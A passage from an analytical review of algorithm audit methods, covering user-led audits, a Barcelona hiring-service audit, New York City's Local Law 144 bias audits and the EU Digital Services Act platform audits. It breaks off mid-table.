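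A sociotechnical audit tests the users as well as the software. *Why am I seeing this* (2024) notes that auditors have traditionally left real users out of their tests to keep control of the conditions. Lam and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), included them in a study of targeted advertising. In the study, 244 paid volunteers installed a browser tool that recorded the advertisements they saw. After a week, the researchers paired the volunteers at random and showed each person the advertisements meant for the other. They collected more than 500,000 advertisements, measured how often the volunteers viewed and clicked on them, and asked the volunteers how interesting and representative the advertisements seemed.

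The volunteers responded better to advertisements aimed at them, but within a week of the swap they had begun to get used to their partner's advertisements. An auditor who tested only the advertising system could have shown that it treated people differently, but not how much this influenced them or whether the influence would last. The result also weakens the claim that companies need detailed personal data to advertise effectively, although one week is too short to show whether people would ever respond to the swapped advertisements as well as to their own.

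### What users find that experts miss

Researchers chose the question in both of those studies, whereas in a user-led audit the people who encounter a system decide what to look for. Experts can test only for problems they think of, and they may never visit the online communities where a moderation system operates.

In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for auditing software that scores online comments for toxicity. Each person rated a few comments. The tool combined these ratings with many other people's to predict how that person would judge thousands more, and showed where the predictions differed from the software's scores. This let each person search a whole dataset for disagreements with the software without reading all of it.

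The participants found some problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. The software was too lenient towards hatred expressed without obvious insults, and too harsh on slurs that members of a minority had reclaimed. Someone who does not know how that community uses the words could easily overlook both mistakes.

However, a disagreement is not always an error. Two members of the same community may judge a reclaimed slur differently, and the tool's predictions may be poor for a person with unusual views. User-led audits are good at finding additional problems, but someone still has to check how widespread each one is and decide whose judgement the software should follow.

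### Objections to qualitative work

Auditees can stage interviews. At AstraZeneca, managers described their own work, the business helped to choose the projects, and everyone knew that the auditors were coming. The accounting scholar Michael Power has called auditing a "ritual of verification", and an audit that relies on prepared answers could fit that description. One of AstraZeneca's auditors said that the richest information came from listening to an answer and asking a relevant follow-up question, which is harder to prepare for than a checklist. Auditors can also put the same question to people with different interests, or watch them work. Harvey and colleagues, for instance, learned what practitioners did as well as what the manual recommended. These precautions help, but a company can prepare several employees as easily as one, so auditors know only what people were willing to say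 until a record or a test supports it.

The samples are also usually small, with 18 interviewees at AstraZeneca, 24 people on the motion capture stage and 17 in the toxicity audit. How much this matters depends on the claim. If one underwriter shows an auditor how to bypass a model's decision, the auditor knows that it is possible, and 50 more interviews would add little. The auditor needs the loan records to say how often underwriters do it. Qualitative researchers go wrong when they claim that a practice is common but only have evidence that it happens.

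A more practical complaint is that auditors hold workshops but engineers rarely change the code as a result. The 2021 survey gives some reason for concern, since few of the auditors who thought it critical to involve those most at risk supplied documentation that they had done so. Upstart is a partial counterexample, because outside criticism changed what went into its model. Before the monitor had tested anything, the company stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' earnings instead. It also adjusted the figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group were, on average, level with the rest. But the critics were national organisations that could attract the attention of senators, and a dozen borrowers at a workshop would not have had the same influence.

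Finally, legal review can serve the client's defence, because a company's lawyers may want an audit that protects it in court. AstraZeneca's audit was meant for its own decision-makers, and the company expected its AI governance to help manage legal risk and strengthen its brand. The Upstart agreement reduced this problem by giving critics a role and requiring public reports, though the published versions leave out the model's impact ratios and error scores as commercially sensitive. The monitor also assumed in Upstart's favour, without testing it, that the company could prove a legitimate business need for its model. Upstart was free to refuse when the monitor recommended a standard that might have cost its lenders money.

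## What statistical tests miss on their own

Auditors who favour output testing and those who favour qualitative work disagree first about whether a sound test of outcomes is enough. Two cases from hiring bear on this question. In Barcelona, an auditor followed candidates through a whole recruitment process and compared what she found with the overall result. In New York City, researchers can examine more than a hundred output tests published under the bias-audit law.

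### Barcelona Activa's hiring service

Barcelona Activa is the city council's economic development agency. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so a person considered for ten jobs appears ten times.

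Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93. Shortlisting rates for some kinds of job looked worse.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
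| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Analysts also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were €1,147 a year lower on average. Women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors, significantly in 12. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio for women was 0.77. People over 55 make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appeared in the data.

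The hiring figure did not show these gaps because it averaged over every kind of job, and women did slightly better than men in the low-paid and part-time ones. It also compared only the start and end of the process, while the gaps in the table arose between them.

### What a map of the process added

Before calculating any ratios, Galdón-Clavell traced the process from vacancy to hire and noted what the agency could check at each stage.

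| Stage | Who decides | What the agency could not check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An employer sends a vacancy | Employer | Whether the requirements are fair, since no procedure exists for reviewing them |
| 2. The agency assigns an analyst | Agency | How one analyst's later decisions compare with another's |
| 3. The analyst chooses search terms | Analyst | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4. The analyst searches TalentClue | Analyst and software | Which filters the analyst used, and how the software matches and ranks people |
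| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Software | Whom the software left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Analyst | Why the analyst rejected someone |
| 7. The employer chooses | Employer | How the employer decided and, in most cases, whom it hired |

No analysis of the 497,000 entries could have recovered the search terms, because nobody wrote them down, though they could matter a great deal. An analyst who searches for *camarero*, the masculine Spanish word for waiter, might miss women who call themselves *camarera*, depending on how the software matches words. TalentClue also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. An age filter could explain why nobody over 55 appeared, but so could a failure to register older people, employers' requirements, or a rule that someone applied when preparing the data.

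The map therefore suggested changes the agency could make, such as logging search terms, that a table of ratios would not have suggested. It also showed that the "system" consisted mostly of people, so an auditor who found no fault in TalentClue's code would still have known little about why women were missing from shortlists.

### What the Barcelona audit proves

Galdón-Clavell lists five disparities that an audit of overall hiring rates would miss: the mid-salary gap, the full-time gap, the salary gaps within sectors, the disadvantage of older women and the absence of people over 55. All five came from statistics. An auditor with the same records and the city's labour force survey could have found them by dividing the data more finely, without knowing about the seven stages. *Gender Shades*, an output test, had already made the case for dividing data more finely. Galdón-Clavell's paper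 describes no interviews with analysts, candidates or employers.

The audit is therefore good evidence against relying on one overall figure, but much weaker evidence that auditors need qualitative methods to detect a disparity. The map was more useful for explaining why the auditor could not identify a cause. The gaps could have come from who registered, how TalentClue filtered them or whom the analysts chose. The auditor could not separate these causes with the available data, which also included nothing on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience.

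Galdón-Clavell too quickly rules out women's preferences as an explanation for the full-time gap. She argues that analysts, not candidates, choose the matches, but an analyst might pass over someone whose profile asks for part-time work. Interviews with a few analysts could have shown whether they did this.

The reassuring hiring figure also rests on incomplete records, because the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after the shortlist. The audit's standard significance tests treat every entry as independent, which overstates certainty when one person accounts for many entries. Men's shortlisting rate was below 9.5% in every salary band but 11.89% overall, so the salary comparison must omit many entries from men who were shortlisted at a higher rate. Some figures also conflict, perhaps because some count people and others count entries. For example, 24% of records reportedly lack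 the candidate's gender, yet women and men each have more than 240,000 entries, which would leave only about 3% with no gender recorded.

Galdón-Clavell also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. She founded and runs Eticas.ai, an audit firm, and the paper recommends continuous monitoring that outside evaluators could support. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the firm built to help employers comply with New York's law. Her interest does not make the ratios wrong, but it is a reason to check the comparison she draws with that law.

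### Would New York's test have passed Barcelona?

According to Galdón-Clavell, an audit limited to overall hiring rates, like the audits New York requires, would find no discrimination in Barcelona Activa's system. The text of the city's rule, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, supports only part of this claim.

Under New York's rule, a selection rate is the share of a group that moves forward after the employer uses the tool, for example to an interview, rather than the share finally hired. In Barcelona, the nearest equivalent is the shortlist. Shortlisting rates averaged about 18% in 2017, with a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between men and women. If the two groups were equal in size, the rates were roughly 21% and 15%, an impact ratio of about 0.69. An auditor following New York's method that year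 would have published a figure well below 0.80. By 2022 the average had fallen to about 9% and the gap to less than 1.3 points, which gives a ratio of at least about 0.86. New York's rule sets no pass mark, so auditors do not have to conclude anything about discrimination.

Galdón-Clavell is right that the rule would not have required the other breakdowns. It covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age, salary or working hours. Barcelona Activa might not have needed an audit at all, because the rule applies only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An agency whose analysts review every profile by hand could argue that it does none of these.

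### What New York requires auditors to calculate

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using a covered tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor must also report how many applicants' group is unknown, and may omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

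The employer then publishes a summary. Under this law it can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.50, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors don't have to interview anyone, examine how the vendor built the tool, or ask whether it measures anything relevant to the job. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics a tool will assess, but not to show that those characteristics matter. One of the rule's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", and an auditor could complete the required calculations without learning what that means.

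Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also do not specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

### Where the required statistics go wrong

The median calculation, which compares the share of each group that scores above the median, can hide a large disparity. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that it cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 4% for women and 16% for men, a ratio of 0.25.

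A statistician can correct this by measuring the gap at the cut-off the employer uses, or at every possible cut-off. But to find out which cut-off matters, someone has to ask the recruiters or look at records of whom they interviewed. Without this modest qualitative work, the auditor may measure the gap at the wrong cut-off.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found further problems in the audits themselves. The research team, which included ACLU staff, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in only 44 reports, because one report could cover several tools or jobs.

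Many audits used pooled data. The rule lets a vendor combine records from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on the result without contributing data. Employers set different cut-offs, so a pooled ratio may not be accurate for any of them. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. They also found identical results in reports by different employers, usually with no explanation.

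About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Ratios calculated from such data can look excellent without measuring how the tool treats real applicants. Readers can discover this only if the report describes where the data came from.

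The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose *n* applicants are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants are unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to that group, its true selection rate would lie between two limits:

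s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

If a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.90. The true ratio could differ if the tool also screened 50 applicants whose sex is unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate for women would be 95/150, or about 63%, which is higher than the men's 50%.

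On this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.80. When they instead assumed that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of these applicants the tool selected, which the rule does not require. The remedy is better records, and more interviews with the vendor would not help much here.

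### Why the published ratios looked good

*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, covers an earlier set of 13 distinct audit reports. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports (2.3%) were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. These results are more consistent than they look, because a single audit contains many ratios. At that 2.3% rate, a report with 30 independent ratios, about the average in the earlier set, would have a roughly even chance of containing at least one below 0.80.

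Nine is still a small number, and the ratios alone cannot show why it is so small. The tools may treat groups fairly, or employers may publish only the flattering results. The interviews that Groves and colleagues conducted for *Auditing Work* provide some evidence for the second explanation. Wright and colleagues report from these interviews that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.80.

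The interviews also showed how people could distort the ratios before anyone calculated them. One auditor said an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Auditors often inferred race or sex from applicants' names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no gender data, so it assumed half its applicants were women because half the population is. An impact ratio based on that assumption would look like any other in a published table.

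The interviews support qualitative work more strongly than the Barcelona audit does, because they uncovered problems that readers of the published statistics could not see. But only some of the 42 people invited agreed to take part, and auditors have an interest in describing a market that needs them. Their impressions also do not establish how many unfavourable audits employers have withheld. Finding out would require comparing all the audits that firms completed with those that employers posted, and neither method has produced that count.

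### Employers that never publish an audit

Even a perfect test can't help applicants if the employer never commissions it. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer they were assigned. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

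An employer without a published audit may not have broken the law, because it might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or might have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer has complied. They explicitly reject the conclusion that about 95% of employers broke the law, though Galdón-Clavell comes close to it by describing all 391 as "covered employers". When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

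Much of the uncertainty comes from how the law defines the software it covers. Two employers can buy the same software, but only one may need an audit because it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition during rule-making, and auditors told them that the result left large loopholes. The law also places its duties on employers, while vendors usually hold the data. Some auditors had to press vendors hard for records, and confidentiality agreements hindered others.

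Employers have a financial reason to interpret the law in their own favour. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more than the maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and publishing a low ratio might help someone bring such a lawsuit. Requiring interviews in every audit would not remove this incentive.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to a note by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The review covered July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's summary, reports that city staff checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's team found at least 17 potential problems at the same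 companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years. Its helpline staff directed only three of the investigators' 12 test calls to the right place.

Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting, another firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement of the laws the department administers.

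Stricter enforcement would produce more audits and more complete ones, but it would not make the median a better cut-off, add age to the required groups or explain why a ratio is low. Missing audits and unanswered complaints are not evidence about what a sound test can detect, though critics who cite New York as proof that output tests fail often combine these enforcement problems with flaws in the required test. The law's narrow calculations are better evidence, but they mainly show what happens when auditors do the minimum, and a defender of output testing could reasonably answer that New York never required a good test.

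### An experiment that would settle the question

Neither case compares a good statistical audit with one that adds qualitative work. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* divides an audit under the New York law into the required ratios, a review of how the organisation governs the tool, and an assessment of its risks. Firms that already work this way could make a first attempt at the comparison with little extra work by publishing which problems each part uncovered and whether anyone corrected them.

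That record would not be conclusive, because an auditor who has talked to recruiters may then choose better statistical tests. A fairer comparison would give two separate teams the same hiring system, data and number of paid hours, since any team will find more with extra time. One team would use only statistics, but could divide the data however it liked. The other would spend some of its hours on interviews, documents and observation. The organisers could plant a few known faults, such as a hidden age filter or a biased cut-off, to count false alarms and missed problems as well as discoveries. They would need to repeat this on several systems, with teams assigned at random, to separate the effect of the methods from the skill of particular auditors.

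Each team should also have to name a cause and propose a remedy for the organisers to try. The statistical team might find every disparity and still recommend the wrong remedy. In Barcelona, both teams would notice that the data included nobody over 55, but only the second team could ask the person who prepared it why.

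## What document review and interviews miss on their own

The person who prepared Barcelona's data could explain why it included nobody over 55, but an auditor would still have to check the explanation. Auditors who rely on company documents and staff accounts constantly face this problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the biggest online platforms and search engines to be audited every year and to publish the reports. These reports form a large public record of how auditors handle the problem.

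The duty covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Nineteen of them published their first reports in late 2024. Each company chooses and pays its own second-party auditor. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, lists the safeguards for the auditor's independence: the firm cannot have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot stay for more than ten consecutive years. Three large professional services firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

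### What the EU's rules say about evidence

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a positive, positive with comments, or negative conclusion on each legal duty. They need high but not absolute confidence in each conclusion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors who cannot get enough evidence to reach a conclusion must explain why.

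The regulation distinguishes "substantive analytical procedures" from tests. In a substantive analytical procedure, auditors study information, such as system logs or records of an algorithm's design, and infer whether the platform complies. In a test, they measure something or run an experiment. Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls, such as the procedure for approving a new advertising setting. They must test compliance with the duty itself only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary.

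The regulation's introductory recitals, which explain the rules but are not binding, go further. They say that methods for auditing algorithms should include tests, and suggest using simulated environments, scraping the live platform and deliberately trying to make the system fail. But auditors who have no doubts can argue that the binding text does not require them to experiment on a recommendation algorithm.

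Auditors also need a standard to compare the platform with, and the regulation tells them to start from the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that this can only mean borrowing the platform's metrics, because auditors must assess compliance with the law, not with the company's reading of it. That interpretation fits the purpose of the act, but the recitals make it easy to assess platforms against their own reading instead. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance.

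### How an assurance engagement gathers evidence

Most of the first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance engagements on non-financial information. Zornetta found that only the auditors of X and Wikipedia did not. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, describe five techniques that the standard takes from financial auditing. The DSA's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling can illustrate each one:

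- **Inspection** means examining records, policies, settings or samples of code. An auditor might read the rule that turns off personalised advertising for users under 18.
- **Observation** means watching someone else carry out a procedure. An engineer might set up an account for a 15-year-old while the auditor looks on.
- **Inquiry** means asking people who know, usually managers. The auditor might ask how the platform decides that a user is a minor.
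- **Confirmation** means getting evidence directly from a third party. An advertiser might confirm that it could not select teenagers as an audience.
- **Re-performance** means repeating a procedure independently. The auditor might rerun the platform's age check on the same accounts and compare the results.

Re-performance comes closest to output testing, but an auditor who repeats a flawed age check will get the same flawed result. Solarova and colleagues also object that all five techniques examine a control at one moment. A bookkeeping control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from its users while engineers keep changing it, so a check in March may provide little evidence of how it behaves in May.

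Zornetta read all 19 audit reports and found that auditors had used document review to identify material inaccuracies in nearly every platform's transparency reports, often by comparing published figures with internal data. An outside tester could not have made that comparison. But the auditors took most of their evidence from the platforms, and few checked whether a platform's transparency report agreed with the decisions it had sent to the EU's public database.

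### Four reports and three legal duties

Solarova and colleagues examined EY's first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok, about 180 pages in total. Two researchers read each report in full and recorded, for every platform and duty, the methods the auditors named, the evidence they cited, the limits they admitted and the conclusions they reached.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
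|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Auditors checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Auditors could not tell whether the options had worked throughout the period |
| Show no profiled advertisements to users who are minors with "reasonable certainty" | Auditors said the system sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" | Auditors took the user's stated age as reasonable certainty | No finding reported on this duty |
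| Do not target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Advertisers could not select such categories | Advertisers were responsible by contract for the data they used | Auditors tested whether the system blocked advertisements containing banned keywords |

Under the definition of a minor that Meta's auditors used, a 13-year-old who enters a false date of birth counts as an adult, so an auditor could check every record and find no breach. Solarova and colleagues attribute the definition to EY, but it probably came from Meta. Holznagel quotes the contract, in which EY declined to give legal interpretations, and EY's report, which left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. Meta showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors, which is a strong safeguard for those users but doesn't protect children who lied about their age.

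YouTube's auditors gave no method or error rate to support their claim about accuracy. The error rate matters because the platform is so large. If a service had ten million users under 18 and recognised 95% of them, an auditor might call it reasonably accurate even though it would treat half a million children as adults.

In its audit of TikTok, KPMG wrote that it could not obtain enough evidence to assess every change to the recommendation systems. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion means that the auditor is reasonably sure the platform broke the rule, not that the auditor lacked the evidence to tell. KPMG's admission therefore does not show that TikTok's controls failed. The difference in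 conclusions does suggest a bad incentive, since auditors who state their doubts may give a client a worse result than auditors who keep quiet. But the sample includes only two firms, so the pattern may only reflect a difference between EY and KPMG.

Solarova and colleagues' study has its own gaps. It reports that KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect children because the Commission was investigating. But the advertising ban is a separate provision, and Holznagel doesn't list it among those KPMG skipped, so KPMG presumably reached a conclusion on it that the study leaves out. Solarova and colleagues also call their four reports the complete set for major social media platforms, while Holznagel counts eight, including the one for X, whose auditor was the most critical.

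None of the checks on sensitive data examined who received the advertisements. An advertiser that cannot target people with diabetes might reach many of them by targeting people interested in sugar-free recipes. KPMG's keyword test would not catch this, and neither would a contract or a list of permitted categories.

### Problems the auditors overlooked

Outsiders have found a few specific cases where auditors missed something, though weak methods alone would not prove this. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not use profiling. According to Holznagel, campaigners pointed out that this option was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, so a user's choice did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem in its audit. Anyone with a phone could have found it by choosing the option, then closing and reopening the app.

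Information from a platform can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which Mousavi and colleagues examined the reasons TikTok gives users for its recommendations. On accounts that had never posted a comment, 34% of the videos carried the explanation "You commented on similar videos". These explanations would have misled an auditor who used them to learn how the algorithm worked.

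The third case concerns X, which must give outside researchers access to its public data. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, reviewed the company's internal processes and judged that it complied. Zornetta notes that the Commission had already preliminarily found that it did not. An auditor could have tested the process by having researchers apply for access.

These examples show that some failures would have taken little effort to detect. Critics picked them because the audits had gone wrong, so they are not evidence of how often such audits fail.

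Some auditors avoided the hardest subjects, a problem that better tests would not have solved. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms. In its Facebook audit, it also skipped 14 provisions that the Commission was investigating, arguing that the investigators might hold contrary evidence. Albert traces this practice to a position paper by the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG.

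FTI's audit of X shows that document review can find problems without an experiment when the auditor is willing to criticise. FTI ignored the industry's advice and was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a platform assessed and reduced risks to society. For example, X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not produce one when FTI asked.

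### What the public reports leave out

The study by Solarova and colleagues is itself a document review and has the same weakness as the audits it criticises. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe the technical procedures in detail. EY may have measured YouTube's error rate without publishing it, so the missing figure is poor evidence that EY never tested the claim, although it is good evidence that outsiders cannot check it. The researchers could not confirm that auditors did what they described, and they thought interviews might be impossible because auditors sign confidentiality agreements.

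These audits also went beyond policies and interviews. EY compared YouTube's code and technical documentation with its public description of how it recommends videos. It also looked at recommendations before and after changing a setting, but did not report how much they changed. If switching off personalisation changed one video in 50, the setting would technically have influenced the recommendations. A match between the code and the description shows that the description is accurate, but doesn't show whether the recommendations are safe for a 14-year-old.

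### Testing advertisements with simulated minors

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users, which they call "algorithmic auditing". They would keep conventional audits for matters such as security and governance, which simulated users cannot assess. Their example is the ban on profiled advertising to minors:

1. The auditors create two groups of accounts that differ only in age, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25.
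2. They give each account an interest, such as beauty, gaming or fitness, and spread interests, genders and EU countries evenly across both groups.
3. Each account searches for and watches videos on its topic to build up a history.
4. For 20 days, software uses each account for up to an hour a day and records what appears.
5. The auditors count the advertisements related to each account's interest and compare the two groups.

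If minors do not see significantly fewer of these advertisements than adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors. Auditors could use the same measure on several platforms, but the paper only proposes the test and reports no results from it.

The rule for interpreting the result needs work. As with impact ratios, a smaller gap can be more statistically significant if the sample is larger. If 30 of 100 advertisements shown to minors matched their interests, against 40 of 100 for adults, the auditors would find profiling, but if the figures were 340 and 400 out of 1,000, the platform would pass. A platform would therefore tend to fail a small test and pass a large one. The law also bans profiled advertising to known minors altogether, so a platform that shows them somewhat less of it than adults still breaks the law.

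Some matching advertisements may not involve profiling. A platform could show a game advertisement next to a gaming video without knowing anything about the viewer. To test for this, auditors could give some 15-year-old accounts a history of gaming videos and others a history of fitness videos, then have all of them watch the same new videos. If the gaming group still saw more game advertisements, the platform would be using their history. The test is simpler for Facebook and Instagram because Meta says it shows minors no advertisements, so a single one would reveal a failure.

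Neither version would identify children the platform misclassifies as adults, because the auditors declare the age of every simulated account. To estimate that error, they would need the platform's age classifications for real users with verified ages. That requires inside access, which the DSA already gives auditors.

Solarova and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Auditors must build separate software for each platform and adjust it for each question. The results of earlier TikTok tests were also hard to reproduce in a recent attempt.

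### The 2025 reports

The second round appeared in late 2025. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the results for 23 services with those of the first year.

| Conclusions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Negative conclusions about recommendation systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% on individual provisions the year before. Platforms may have improved, or they may have produced better paperwork for auditors. KPMG attributes the earlier negative conclusions to insufficient controls, which fits either explanation. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in showing that audits work.

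The methods seem to have changed much less than the results. KPMG found that auditors still described their testing inconsistently and had no common approach to the protection of minors. On that duty, 52% of conclusions were positive, 24% were positive with comments and 10% were negative. Auditors could not reach a conclusion in the remaining 14% of cases, several of which were social media platforms under investigation. On the separate advertising ban, auditors found technical errors that had occasionally let advertisements reach users under 18, but KPMG does not say how they found them.

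X replaced FTI with BDO, another member of the European Contact Group, after refusing to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. Albert reports that BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. According to KPMG, BDO's other conclusions were all positive, some with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. EY faced the same situation at Facebook and Instagram and gave no overall opinion. Under the regulation, a negative overall opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, so readers cannot safely compare these overall opinions.

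### The 2026 reports and the Commission's response

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and some are still missing. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. This gives auditors a standard that the platforms did not write, but it does not change how auditors gather evidence. FTI, now auditing Pornhub, found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across the site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives. FTI rejected that argument. Here too, the auditor could reach a critical conclusion without simulating any users.

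The Commission has done more to use the audits than to correct them. According to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025), the Commission and national regulators drew on the first round of audits for a report on recurring risks. But Albert noted that by December 2025 the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may skip duties under investigation.

A second report, published on 1 July by the European Board for Digital Services (2026) with the Commission, covers the protection of minors and may have more effect on methods. Under the delegated regulation, if such a report points to a risk that the auditor will reach a wrong conclusion, the auditor must treat this as a reasonable doubt, which makes tests compulsory. The report probably came too late to change much in 2026. Google says that EY finished its 2025 audits on 27 August, and if others kept to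 a similar timetable this year, auditors had about two months left when the report came out. The 2027 audits will better show whether it leads to more testing.

On 4 December 2026 the Commission opened a six-week call for evidence on how the Digital Services Act (DSA) has worked. Scott (2026) writes in *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* that the review will consider how companies comply and what part outside groups should play in enforcement. Researchers who favour simulated users could use the review to ask for binding rules that require algorithms to be tested whether or not the auditor has doubts.

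The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and under the regulation's timetable its first audit report is due by about the end of 2027. Under the recitals, auditors of applications built on large language models should assess the company's controls first, then choose their tests based on how strong those controls are. An auditor impressed by OpenAI's written safeguards could therefore run very few tests on ChatGPT itself.

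## Whether broader methods and independent auditors lead to change

Testing ChatGPT more thoroughly would benefit its users only if OpenAI fixed the problems auditors found. Auditors who find more problems do not necessarily get more of them fixed. One team might find ten faults in a hiring tool and see the vendor correct one, while another finds three and persuades the vendor to correct them all. Most auditors in the 2021 survey had recommended changes that were never made. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who helped run the survey, says in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that auditors can do "a quality audit and still not get accountability from the company".

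### What followed from different kinds of audit

Birhane and colleagues compared the 341 academic papers they reviewed with six kinds of audit practice outside universities. They recorded the methods each group used and any changes that followed.

| Auditors | Main methods | What followed |
|---|---|---|
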